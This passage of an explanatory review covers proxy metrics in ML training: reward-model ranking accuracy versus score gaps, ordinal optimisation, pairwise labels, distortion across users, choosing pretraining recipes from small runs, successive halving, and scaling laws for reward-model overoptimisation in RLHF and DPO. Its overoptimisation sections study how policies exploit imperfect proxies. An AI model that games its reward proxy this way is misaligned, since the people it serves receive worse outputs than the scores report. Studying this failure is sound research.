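Sun and colleagues also argue that developers don't need the gaps. They call a reward model order-consistent if it puts any two outputs in the same order as the true reward, which makes the proxy a strictly increasing function of the true reward. Their definition includes pairs of outputs to different prompts, so it is stricter than necessary for choosing among outputs to one prompt. They say that order consistency is enough for optimisation by sampling, which matches the best-of-n result above.

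Sun and colleagues use agreement with labellers as the target instead of the true order. They assume labellers do no worse than chance and are right more often when the gap is larger. On a pair where labellers are right 80% of the time, a reward model with the correct order matches 80% of labels, and one with the wrong order matches 20%. The order that matches the most labels is therefore the true order, even though many labels are wrong.

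Their formal guarantee is a lot weaker than this suggests. Suppose a reward model agrees with at least a share 1 − δε of the labels, where δ and ε are small numbers. Suppose also that labellers are almost always right on all but a share κ of the pairs. Then the model orders at least this share of pairs correctly:

1 − 4ε − κ − δ

With δ and ε both at 0.05, the reward model has to agree with 99.75% of labels, and the formula guarantees that it gets 75% of pairs right, minus κ. If 5% of labels are wrong, no reward model can be expected to agree with more than 95% of new ones. The formula can then guarantee at most about 11%, which is worse than tossing a coin. Labels in the paper's experiments were wrong 5% to 38% of the time. The result is best read as describing what happens when labels are close to perfect.

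The experiments are more informative. Sun and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry reward models with simple classifiers that predict from a single output whether it won its comparison. They did over 12,000 runs on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, with gold reward models in place of human labellers. The classifiers generally did better, especially when many labels were wrong, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% were wrong. This suggests that a reward model can be useful without Bradley-Terry's estimates of the gaps in reward between outputs.

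However, they measured success by the gold reward of the best of 500 outputs, and best-of-n doesn't use the gaps. They chose best-of-n partly because training a policy for each run would have taken too much compute. So the experiments don't test whether accurate gaps matter for policy gradient.

### Why order is cheaper to learn than value

Engineers faced the same issue when they used noisy simulations to compare designs for factories and computer networks. Glynn and Juneja (2015), in *Selecting the best system and multi-armed bandits*, credit Ho and colleagues with observing in 1992 that finding out which design is better takes less simulation than finding out how good each one is. This observation led to the field called *ordinal optimisation*.

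Suppose a developer measures each of two options n times and compares the averages. The measurement noise is Gaussian, and the options' true values differ by half its standard deviation.

| Measurements of each option | Chance of the wrong order | Standard error of the estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 1.41 |
| 8 | 16% | 0.50 |
| 32 | 2.3% | 0.25 |
| 128 | 0.003% | 0.125 |

The last column is in standard deviations of the noise, so the true gap is 0.5. After 32 measurements of each option, the developer can be fairly sure which is better but has only a rough idea of how much better. Going from 32 to 128 measurements halves the standard error and makes a wrong order about 700 times less likely.

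The order of two options is wrong only when the error in the estimated gap between them is larger than the true gap and in the opposite direction. As the number of measurements n grows, the probability of an error that large falls exponentially, while the typical size of the error falls only as 1/√n.

Ranking nearly tied options still takes many measurements. If the gap between the options were a tenth as large, the developer would need 3,200 measurements of each to get the error rate down to 2.3%, though choosing the worse option would also lose only a tenth as much.

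Glynn and Juneja show that when measurements can be arbitrarily large, no procedure can guarantee a chosen error rate with a finite expected number of measurements without further information. An extremely rare and extremely large value could always change which option has the higher average. A known limit on the size of the measurements, or on certain averages of them, solves this problem.

Systematic error is a more serious limit for proxies. If a proxy overrates the worse of two options by more than the true gap between them, the probability of ranking them correctly falls exponentially toward zero as measurements are added.

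The textbook chapter *Ordinal Optimization Fundamentals* adds a second way to save effort, which is to accept any of the top few options instead of insisting on the best. Its example takes 200 designs with true scores of 1 to 200, where lower is better, and adds a random number between 0 and 100 to each score. By a rough calculation, keeping the 12 designs with the lowest noisy scores yields about five of the 12 best on average, and almost always at least one. Picking 12 at random yields at least one of the 12 best only 53% of the time.

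People also find comparisons easier than scores. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave crowdworkers seven tasks, such as estimating people's ages from photographs. Some workers estimated a number for each item, and others said which of two items had the higher number. The researchers converted the first group's numbers into comparisons to see which group ordered the items more accurately.

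Comparing produced fewer errors in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17% for workers who compared and 46% for those who gave numbers. For the quality of advertising taglines, the rates were much closer, at 29% and 31%. The taglines had no correct answers, so the error there is the rate at which workers disagreed. Comparing was also faster in every task, though this may be partly because workers had fewer answers to give. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by first scoring each one.

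Comparisons also avoid differences in how generously people score, as *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out. A strict marker and a lenient one may give very different numbers and still agree on which essay is better. But because a score can carry more information than a comparison, Shah and colleagues recommend comparisons only when they are accurate enough to make up for this, and suggest testing both methods on a few items with known answers.

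### Where the size of the gaps matters

With a KL penalty of weight λ, the best policy for a proxy r̂ has a known formula:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( r̂(y) / λ )

Each output's probability depends on its score, so changing the scores can change the probabilities even if the order stays the same. Suppose three outputs are equally likely under the base policy, λ = 1, and the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2. A proxy that scores them 0, 1.9 and 2 ranks them correctly but makes the middle output look almost as good as the best one.

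| True reward | Proxy | Probability after optimising the true reward | Probability after optimising the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9% | 7% |
| 1 | 1.9 | 24% | 44% |
| 2 | 2 | 67% | 49% |
| **Average true reward** | | **1.58** | **1.42** |

The base policy averages 1.00, so the proxy produces about three-quarters of the possible gain despite ranking every pair correctly. Part of the loss occurs because the proxy moves the policy less far from the base policy than the true reward does. If the developer lowers λ to about 0.79, the policy moves as far as it did with the true reward, and the average rises to 1.47. The rest of the loss occurs because training on the proxy gives the middle output too much probability. Best-of-2, by contrast, averages 1.44 with either reward.

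Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact formula for the gain in true reward:

gain = Cov( r\*, exp(r̂/λ) / average of exp(r̂/λ) )

The covariance and the average are both over the base policy's outputs. The formula gives 0.42 for the proxy in the table, as expected. It uses the proxy's values rather than its ranks, so two proxies with the same ranking accuracy can produce different gains.

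Monteiro Paes and colleagues also find that the loss in true reward from using a proxy grows as λ falls. In the example, the loss grows at first, from 0.15 at λ = 1 to 0.27 at λ = 0.1, but then drops to less than 0.01 at λ = 0.02. With almost no penalty, the policy puts nearly all its probability on the output the proxy scores highest, which in this case is also the best output by true reward. So the relative-accuracy argument works again in the limit of very strong optimisation, if the proxy's top choice is correct. That condition is hard to rely on in practice, because a single badly overrated output does the most damage when optimisation is very strong.

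Gaps can also matter without any KL penalty. A model often can't predict whether an attempt will succeed, so in effect it chooses between styles of writing. Suppose a cautious style always produces the output worth 1, while an ambitious style produces the output worth 2 in 60% of attempts and the output worth 0 otherwise. The ambitious style is better, with an average true reward of 1.2 compared with 1. But its average proxy reward is also 1.2, while the cautious style's is 1.9, so training favours caution. The proxy ranks the two styles wrongly even though it ranks every output correctly. Best-of-n does better here because it chooses among finished outputs.

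The gaps between scores also matter when developers add several proxies together. Suppose answer X scores 1 for helpfulness and 3 for safety, while answer Y scores 3 and 2. Y has the higher total, 5 to 4. If the helpfulness proxy instead scores the answers 1 and 1.5, it still puts them in the right order, but X now has the higher total, 4 to 3.5. Rubrics have this problem whenever a developer adds up points for different criteria. The gaps matter in the KL-penalised reward for the same reason, because it is the sum of a score and a penalty.

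The gaps between scores also affect how fast a policy trains. Razin and colleagues show that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy very slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the policy is likely to produce, because the advantages are then close to zero.

### Comparisons across prompts and fixed standards

Developers often use reward models for more than choosing among outputs to one prompt. They might keep every output that scores above 1 as training data. If two answers to an easy question score 3 and 4, and two answers to a hard question score −1 and 0, this rule keeps the worse answer to the easy question and discards the better answer to the hard one. Comparisons within each prompt can't show whether this is a mistake, because adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change their order. The difference in scores between the prompts may come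 from how the network happened to generalise.

Training also involves trade-offs between prompts, because a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. If a proxy exaggerates the gaps between responses to programming prompts tenfold, those prompts will dominate the updates, and the policy may get better at programming but worse at other tasks. GRPO's rescaling removes this problem.

One remedy is to ask labellers to compare responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues argue that this also makes labels more accurate. Two responses from one model to the same prompt are often similar in quality. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more, which makes the better one easier to identify. In one of their worked examples, quadrupling the variance of the true reward raises the share of correct labels from 67% to 78%.

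Comparisons across prompts also produced better reward models in their experiments, especially when outputs to the same prompt were close in quality. But the labels came from a gold reward model, which by design scores outputs to every prompt on the same scale. A person may have no stable opinion on whether a good poem is better than a good explanation of a tax rule.

A ranking also can't show whether an output is good enough to use. If a model writes five sets of dosing instructions and all five are dangerous, a perfect ranking will only identify the least dangerous one. "Good enough" in ordinal optimisation has the same limitation, because it means near the top of the available options rather than above some standard. A reference point helps. Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of human-written summaries to 0, so a positive score means the reward model rates a summary above that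 average. A developer who needs to know whether outputs are safe still has to check some of them against the safety standard itself.

### People whose preferences differ in strength

In the Bradley-Terry model, disagreement implies that two outputs are close in value. But people may also disagree because they want different things. One person may strongly prefer one answer while four others slightly prefer another, and a single choice from each person doesn't show how strong their preferences are.

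Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much this can lower the average utility over all users, which they take as the objective. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every output, and assume that each user's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with that user's own utilities. The *distortion* of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

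A number k (β in the paper) describes how consistently users choose what they prefer. A user with utilities of 1 and 0 for two outputs picks the better one 73% of the time if k is 1, and 99.3% of the time if k is 5. If each user makes only one comparison, then with enough possible outputs no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

This is 1.08 for k = 1 and 2.5 for k = 5, so with fairly consistent users, even the best method may achieve only 40% of the possible average utility. More data doesn't help, because the result already assumes an unlimited number of users.

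The proof uses a population in which a minority cares strongly about one output. Let k be 5, and suppose that 20% of users get a utility of 1 from output A and 0 from every other output. The other 80% get 0 from A and 0.1 from each of the other outputs. The minority almost always chooses A, and the majority chooses the other output about 62% of the time. A therefore wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, so it looks no better than the other outputs based on votes alone. But its average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

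Distortion increases with k, so more consistent users make the problem worse. Randomness in users' choices gives some information about how strong their preferences are, because people choose less predictably when they hardly care. With very consistent users, a slight preference and a strong one produce the same vote.

RLHF can do worse than this limit. Gölz and colleagues show that for large k its distortion is at least about k, even without a constraint on the KL divergence. With a constraint, the distortion can grow exponentially in k.

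Their example for the exponential case has three outputs. Most users love C, like A slightly and don't want B at all, while a tiny minority loves B. Labellers almost always compare A or B with C, and both usually lose. B wins slightly more often because of the minority, so the reward model scores it above A. But the base policy almost never writes C, and the KL limit keeps it that way. Training can therefore only shift the policy between A and B, and it shifts it towards B, which almost nobody wants. The example depends on labellers seeing a very different mix of outputs from what the base policy writes. How bad RLHF can get when the two mixes match is an open question.

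An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback avoids the extra loss. It looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy within the same KL limit, without giving each output a score. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the formula above, so no method has a better worst case when each user makes one comparison.

These are worst cases, and they don't show how much utility ordinary RLHF loses with real users. But they also apply outside training. Chatbot Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to votes from people with very different tasks, so its top-ranked model could in principle be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked one.

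Collecting several comparisons from each user could help, because a method could then use patterns in each person's choices. In the example with the 20% minority, the users who choose A would do so almost every time, while the others would be much less predictable. RLHF and Nash learning don't use such patterns, and Gölz and colleagues show that the same lower limit still applies to both.

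## Choosing training recipes from small, cheap runs

Developers also rely on proxies before training begins, when they choose data and settings. They may have dozens of candidate recipes for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but enough money for only one full-size run. So they train a small model with each recipe, then train the large model with the recipe that scored best. The small model's score is the proxy, and the score the large model would get from the same recipe corresponds to the true reward.

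As with best-of-n, only the ranking of the candidates matters. Small models score far below large ones on most tests, but this isn't a problem if the recipes that work best for small models also work best for large ones.

### Decision accuracy and prediction error

*Decision accuracy* is the share of pairs of candidate recipes that the small runs rank in the same order as the large runs. It is ranking accuracy applied to recipes instead of outputs, and guessing gives 50%. *Prediction error* is the distance between the large model's forecast score and its actual score.

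Scores can be far off but in the right order, as with the three summaries earlier, or close but in the wrong order. If a large model scores 50, 51 and 52 with three recipes, forecasts of 51.2, 51 and 50.8 are off by only 0.8 points on average but put every pair in the wrong order.

Measuring decision accuracy requires training the large models too. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) did this for 25 pretraining datasets, which differed in their sources, filtering and removal of duplicates. On each dataset they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), with three random seeds per size, or 1,050 models in all. They trained each model on about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the small models needed less compute both because of their size and because they were trained on less text. For the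 correct order, they ranked the datasets by the large models' average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They averaged this accuracy over the three seeds, because changing only the seed could move a benchmark score by a couple of points.

Models with 150 million parameters ordered about 80% of the 300 pairs correctly. Each took about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter model, so testing all 25 datasets this way takes about half the compute of one large run. Accuracy rose steadily with each tenfold increase in compute, but the amount needed depended heavily on the benchmark. Small models could predict the order on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with a hundred-thousandth of the large models' compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, only the large runs themselves did better than a trivial prediction.

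Developers can also train several sizes on each dataset and extrapolate, using a formula called a scaling law. The version that Magnusson and colleagues used by default first predicts a model's loss (its average error in predicting text, where lower is better) from the training compute C:

L(C) = A / C^α + E

It then converts the predicted loss into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. Unlike a comparison at a single small size, this method can in principle predict that one dataset will overtake another as models grow. But none of the eight versions tested made better decisions than the single-size comparison did for the same compute. The more accurate versions missed the large models' scores by about 3 points on average, which is enough to reverse the predicted order of many pairs of datasets with close scores, unless the errors are similar across datasets.

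### Which score to take from a small model

Accuracy is a poor measure for very small models because they get most hard questions wrong whatever their training data. Suppose a model trained on one dataset gives the right answer a probability of 5%, a model trained on another gives it 10%, and both give some wrong answer 30%. Both models get the question wrong, so accuracy shows no difference between the datasets, even though the second model gives the right answer twice the probability.

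Magnusson and colleagues found that this probability usually predicted the large models' order at least as well as accuracy did. Using it, they ordered over 80% of pairs correctly on several benchmarks with small runs that used 0.01% of the large models' compute, about the amount needed to train the 10-million-parameter model in their collection. These benchmarks included two programming tests on which small models' accuracy had been almost useless as a predictor. The probability didn't help on two maths benchmarks.

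The total probability of all the listed answers, right and wrong, worked about as well. Measures that penalised probability on wrong answers behaved more like accuracy. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the total may reflect how much text on the subject a model has read. If so, the small runs partly measured whether a dataset covered the subject, which can affect a model's probabilities long before the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. The advantage over accuracy shrank as the small runs grew, and accuracy became the better predictor once they used more than about a tenth of the large models' compute.

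A smooth measure can still be a poor proxy. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that loss on generic text is smooth but correlates poorly with performance on actual tasks. A measure is more useful when the spread in scores between datasets is large compared with the noise in each score. *Signal and Noise* (2025) tested this on the DataDecide models, measuring noise as the fluctuation over a model's last five checkpoints (copies saved during training). The ratio of spread to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with a benchmark's decision accuracy, while neither spread nor noise alone predicted that accuracy.

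### How a shared learning rate can reverse the order

DataDecide used the same training settings for every dataset at a given model size. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that datasets should instead be compared by their best results after tuning, because the team that trains the large model will tune its settings to the chosen dataset. Shared settings may suit one dataset better than another, which would make the comparison unfair.

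They found that the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, mattered most. They trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM, a widely used web dataset, and on a version of it with stricter removal of repetitive text. DCLM gave better results at one common learning rate, but the stricter version gave better results at a slightly higher one.

A single training step shows how this can happen. With learning rate η, the change in loss on held-out text is approximately

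−η·a + (η²/2)·b

Here a measures how closely the step's direction matches the direction that lowers the held-out loss, and b measures how much the curvature of the loss reduces the benefit of a long step. Suppose one dataset has a = 1 and b = 4, and another has a = 0.9 and b = 2. The first lowers the loss more at η = 0.02 (by 0.0192, compared with 0.0176), but the second lowers it more at η = 0.2 (by 0.14, compared with 0.12).

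At a low enough learning rate only a matters, so Wang and colleagues propose training the small models with learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They tested this on 23 datasets, tuning the large models' settings separately for each one. The Spearman rank correlation between small and large models (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and above 0.92 at the low rates. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, correlations of 0.75 and 0.92 mean that about 78% and 88% of pairs are in the right order.

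By that conversion, ordinary practice did only slightly worse here than in DataDecide. But an average over all pairs can hide large mistakes among the highest-ranked datasets. Wang and colleagues also calculated how much worse a developer would do by running full-size tests on only the few datasets that the small models ranked highest. With standard learning rates, the best of those few could have a loss more than 0.25 above that of the best dataset overall. That gap is large, since the best and worst datasets in one group of six differed by little more than 0.2 after tuning.

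A model trained at such a low learning rate learns very slowly, so its score on each dataset is an even worse estimate of what a large model would achieve, but the method ranks the datasets more accurately. It also allows shorter runs. With a 70-million-parameter model, the correlation was already above 0.95 about a quarter of the way through training.

The supporting proof covers only a simplified type of network, and the largest models in the experiments had about 1 billion parameters. The quantity a is also largest for training data that resembles the held-out text. If the developer chooses held-out text that doesn't represent the model's intended use, a low learning rate will give a very stable ranking by the wrong standard.

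### Rankings that reverse with scale

Rankings from small runs often hold in larger ones. *Olmix* (2026) compares mixtures of data sources. Its rankings from models with at least 15 million parameters had a correlation above 0.89 with those from 1-billion-parameter models, but the correlation fell to 0.73 for 1-million-parameter models. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) screened filters for web text at a single small scale and reports that their order held in larger runs.

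But a large model sometimes needs a different recipe from a small one. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, with five filtered versions of it. The unfiltered text was the worst of the six when compute was low but the best when there was enough, and larger models reached that point earlier in training. With 15-million-parameter models, the unfiltered text seemed unlikely to overtake four of the filtered versions however long training lasted, so a developer who screened with models of that size would have rejected it.

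This is probably because these models were trained on the same text many times. The strictest filter kept only 2.1% of the sample, and a large model eventually stops learning anything new from so little text. A developer with more text than compute has less need to repeat it. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens, leaving the text unfiltered might become the best choice at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, over a billion times the compute of DataDecide's largest runs.

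Repetition also causes the reversals studied in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (Wang and Kanamori, 2026). Wang and Kanamori mixed a scarce collection of 100 million tokens with ordinary web text and varied the number of passes over the scarce collection. When that collection was mathematical and scientific text, 16 passes gave a lower loss than 8 at 50 million parameters. But 8 passes were better by 0.10 nats at 80 million parameters and by about 0.5 nats at 520 million, with all twelve pairs of runs agreeing.

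Suppose recipe B's loss is lower than recipe A's by a margin m in the small runs. Moving to the large size changes both losses, and the order reverses if and only if the change favours A by more than m. For example, if B leads by 0.05 and the larger size lowers A's loss by 0.15 more than B's, A wins by 0.10. More small runs at the same size will measure m more precisely, but they provide no information about the change, so they can't remove the systematic error in the small-run comparison.

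Runs at several small sizes can help predict the best number of passes over the training data for a larger model. Wang and Kanamori trained models of 35, 50 and 80 million parameters with seven different numbers of passes, extended the trend for each, and kept the three that looked most promising for 520 million parameters. On both medical papers and court decisions, those three always included the best of the seven at the large size. Reusing only the best number of passes from the 80-million-parameter models would have raised the loss by 0.85 nats on medical papers and 2.49 on court decisions. Even with the top three from that size, the loss would have been 0.21 and 0.66 nats higher. They estimate the whole procedure takes about a third of the compute needed to train all seven at the large size.

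Extrapolation may have worked better here than in DataDecide because the candidates differed in only one number, whose best value fell steadily as models grew. DataDecide's datasets differed in many ways, and Magnusson and colleagues could not easily tell real reversals from noise.

Even when recipes keep the same order at larger scale, a shrinking gap between them can change which one is worth using. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) compared ten optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to a model's parameters. The best newer ones trained a 0.1-billion-parameter model 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, the standard optimiser, but a 1.2-billion-parameter model only 1.1 times as fast. If each step of a newer optimiser takes 20% more compute, it is worth using on the small model but not on the large one. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) adds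 that the order can reverse during a run, with one optimiser ahead at an intermediate checkpoint and another at the end.

### Successive halving

A training run's early results can be a proxy for its final result. *Successive halving* trains every candidate for a short time, drops the worse half, trains the survivors for longer, and repeats until one is left. In *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015) applied this algorithm, from earlier work by Karnin and colleagues, to choosing training settings. It typically reached comparable accuracy about ten times faster than the methods they compared it with.

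The algorithm divides the budget equally between rounds. With 16 candidates there are four rounds, so a budget of 64,000 training steps allows 16,000 per round.

| Round | Candidates | New steps for each | Total steps for each | Candidates kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4,000 | 7,000 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 8,000 | 15,000 | 1 |

Training all 16 candidates for 15,000 steps would take 240,000 steps, nearly four times as many. Spreading the 64,000 steps evenly would give each candidate only 4,000. Successive halving uses most of its steps on the candidates hardest to tell apart. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a more general version that keeps a third or a quarter of the candidates in each round instead of half.

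The method fails when the eventual winner starts slowly. Suppose that after t thousand steps most candidates have a loss of about 3 + 1/t, while one has a loss of 2.8 + 2/t. After 1,000 steps the slow starter's loss is 4.8 and the others' is about 4.0, so it is eliminated in the first round. It would have caught up at 5,000 steps, and by 15,000 its loss would have been 2.93, compared with about 3.07 for the others.

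Jamieson and Talwalkar show that an early comparison is certain to be right once each loss is closer to its final value than half the gap between the two final values. In this example the final gap is 0.2, so each loss must be within 0.1 of its final value, which takes the slow starter 20,000 steps. The condition is stricter than necessary, since the correct order appears soon after 5,000 steps. A developer who doesn't know how fast the losses will settle can't tell whether it has been met, so they can never completely rule out a candidate that is behind.

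How much this matters depends on how often the curves cross, as *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (2024) points out. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) tested this by using successive halving to choose among traditional learning algorithms for tabular data, with the amount of training data in place of training time. It almost always chose the best or second best of five algorithms whose curves rarely crossed, but did so less often among five whose curves often crossed.

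A longer first round protects slow starters, but it takes a lot of compute because every candidate is still being trained. In the example, a first round of 6,000 steps per candidate would keep the slow starter from being eliminated, but that round alone would take 96,000 steps in total, 50% more than the whole original schedule.

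## How true reward changes as a proxy is optimised

Best-of-n picks the output with the best proxy score, just as a developer picks the training recipe that scores best in small runs. The gain in true reward depends on the number of candidates and how closely the proxy score follows the true reward. In one simple case the gain can be calculated exactly, which makes the experimental results easier to interpret.

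### Selection when the errors are independent

Suppose the true rewards of the outputs to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The proxy adds a normally distributed error that is unrelated to the true reward. If ρ is the correlation between proxy and true reward over the base policy's outputs, best-of-n raises the average true reward by

gain = ρ · σ · mₙ

where mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The winning output's proxy score is, on average, mₙ of the proxy's standard deviations above the mean. For normal variables with correlation ρ, an output that is z standard deviations above the mean on one is on average ρz above it on the other.

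The table uses ρ = 0.7, so the errors vary about as much as the true rewards. Both gains are in standard deviations of the true reward.

| n | KL (nats) | mₙ | Gain in true reward | Gain in proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 1.47 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 2.52 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 4.63 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 4.27 | 2.99 | 6.10 |

At every n, the true reward rises 49% (ρ²) as much as the proxy score. A developer who watched only the proxy would therefore overestimate the gain by a factor of about two. Raising n would still never lower the true reward.

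For large n, mₙ is close to √(2 log n), and the KL divergence is close to log n − 1. The gain therefore grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence, which is why several of the papers below plot reward against d = √KL.

Independent normal error therefore slows the growth of true reward but does not reverse it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves the identity behind this result and shows that it also holds approximately when the errors are small and bounded instead of normal. If the true reward falls while the proxy score rises, one of these assumptions must be wrong. The errors may have heavy tails, which the next section discusses, or they may depend on the output, as they did for the checker that favoured one kind of wrong answer.

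### The first measured curves

Before 2022, researchers had often seen quality fall under heavy optimisation, but human labels cost too much for them to measure the relationship in detail. Gao and colleagues replaced the human labellers with a gold model, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They compared 100,000 pairs of outputs, labelling the one with the higher gold score in each pair as better, and held back a tenth of the comparisons for testing.

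They then trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one, using best-of-n and, separately, reinforcement learning (PPO) without a KL penalty. They shifted the gold scores so that the base policy averaged 0, and scaled them to a standard deviation of 1.

In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell. These formulas fitted the curves well, with different values of α and β for each method:

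| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Peak at d = | α / (2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α² / (4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain back to zero at | 4 times the peak's KL | about 7.4 times the peak's KL |

The peaks are where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which gives d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning it is α − β log d − β, which gives log d = α/β − 1. Substituting these values into the formulas gives the heights. (One caption in the paper calls α/(2β) the maximum score, but it is the location of the peak.)

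With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, best-of-n would peak at 6.25 nats with a gain of 1.25, and lose all of that gain by 25 nats. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, reinforcement learning would peak at about 20 nats with a gain of 1.79, and lose all of it by about 148 nats.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the base policy. Gao and colleagues tried versions without this flaw, but those fitted or extrapolated less well.

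With independent normal errors, as in the selection example, best-of-n would have a β of about zero and an α of about 1.4ρ. Gao and colleagues attribute much of the gap between α and the proxy's own slope to this harmless kind of error, and β mainly to the proxy's failures on outputs unlike its training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better because that was true throughout its training data. This reading is plausible, but the experiment measured only the combined effect of these causes.

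### What moves the peak

As the number of proxy parameters grew, β fell smoothly for both methods, while α for reinforcement learning hardly changed. A larger proxy therefore didn't make early training much more efficient, but the policy could be optimised further before the gold reward started to fall.

More labelled comparisons also helped, though Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how much. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same ones four times produced no improvement.

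Changing the policy's size had less effect on overoptimisation, though Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner.

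A KL penalty didn't improve the gold reward at any given KL divergence. It only made training settle earlier, much like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and also took more KL to overoptimise. KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods because a policy can change in many ways that affect neither the gold reward nor the proxy score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

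The formula also predicts a benefit from refitting the proxy during training. Suppose a developer splits a run that covers a distance d into k equal stages, with a new proxy for each stage, and that α and β stay the same. Each stage then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total is

d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra term, βd log k, removes part of the loss due to β but leaves α unchanged. Gao and colleagues didn't test this extrapolation, and it must fail for large k because the formula is unreliable over very short distances.

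### Training without a separate reward model

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that have no separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the formula from earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty, π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ). Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = λ log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ] + constant

DPO substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss, where the constant cancels, so the developer can train the policy directly on labelled pairs. The policy then serves as its own reward model, and its implied scores can be wrong, as any proxy's can.

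In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven strengths of the KL constraint. Instead of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to one from the dataset.

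For all three methods, loosening the constraint first raised the win rate and then lowered it. Many loosely constrained runs reached their best win rate after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimisation with IPO. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer summaries changed the curve but didn't prevent the fall in win rate.

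The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The results therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but they don't show which formula is right.

Very different policies can fit the same labelled pairs equally well, which helps to explain why these methods fail. Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, all equally likely under the base policy. The data contain two labelled comparisons of the first and second outputs, with opposite results. The loss is lowest when these two outputs are equally likely. A policy that gives each of them 49% therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 1% each and puts 98% on the third output, which no labeller has seen.

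Rafailov and colleagues also compared each policy's win rate with how accurately its implied scores predicted human preferences. Among models of the same size, they found no clear relationship.

### How the gain grows with preference data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a rule for the effect of data that Gao and colleagues couldn't find. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

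√min(log M, K)

They derive it from a simple model in which a policy picks one response from a large pool. The true rewards in the pool are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a possible answer to a given prompt with probability p. The developer learns which response is better in M pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards. The policy can then move at most K nats from a base policy whose choices are unrelated to the rewards. Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy can gain more than

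σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

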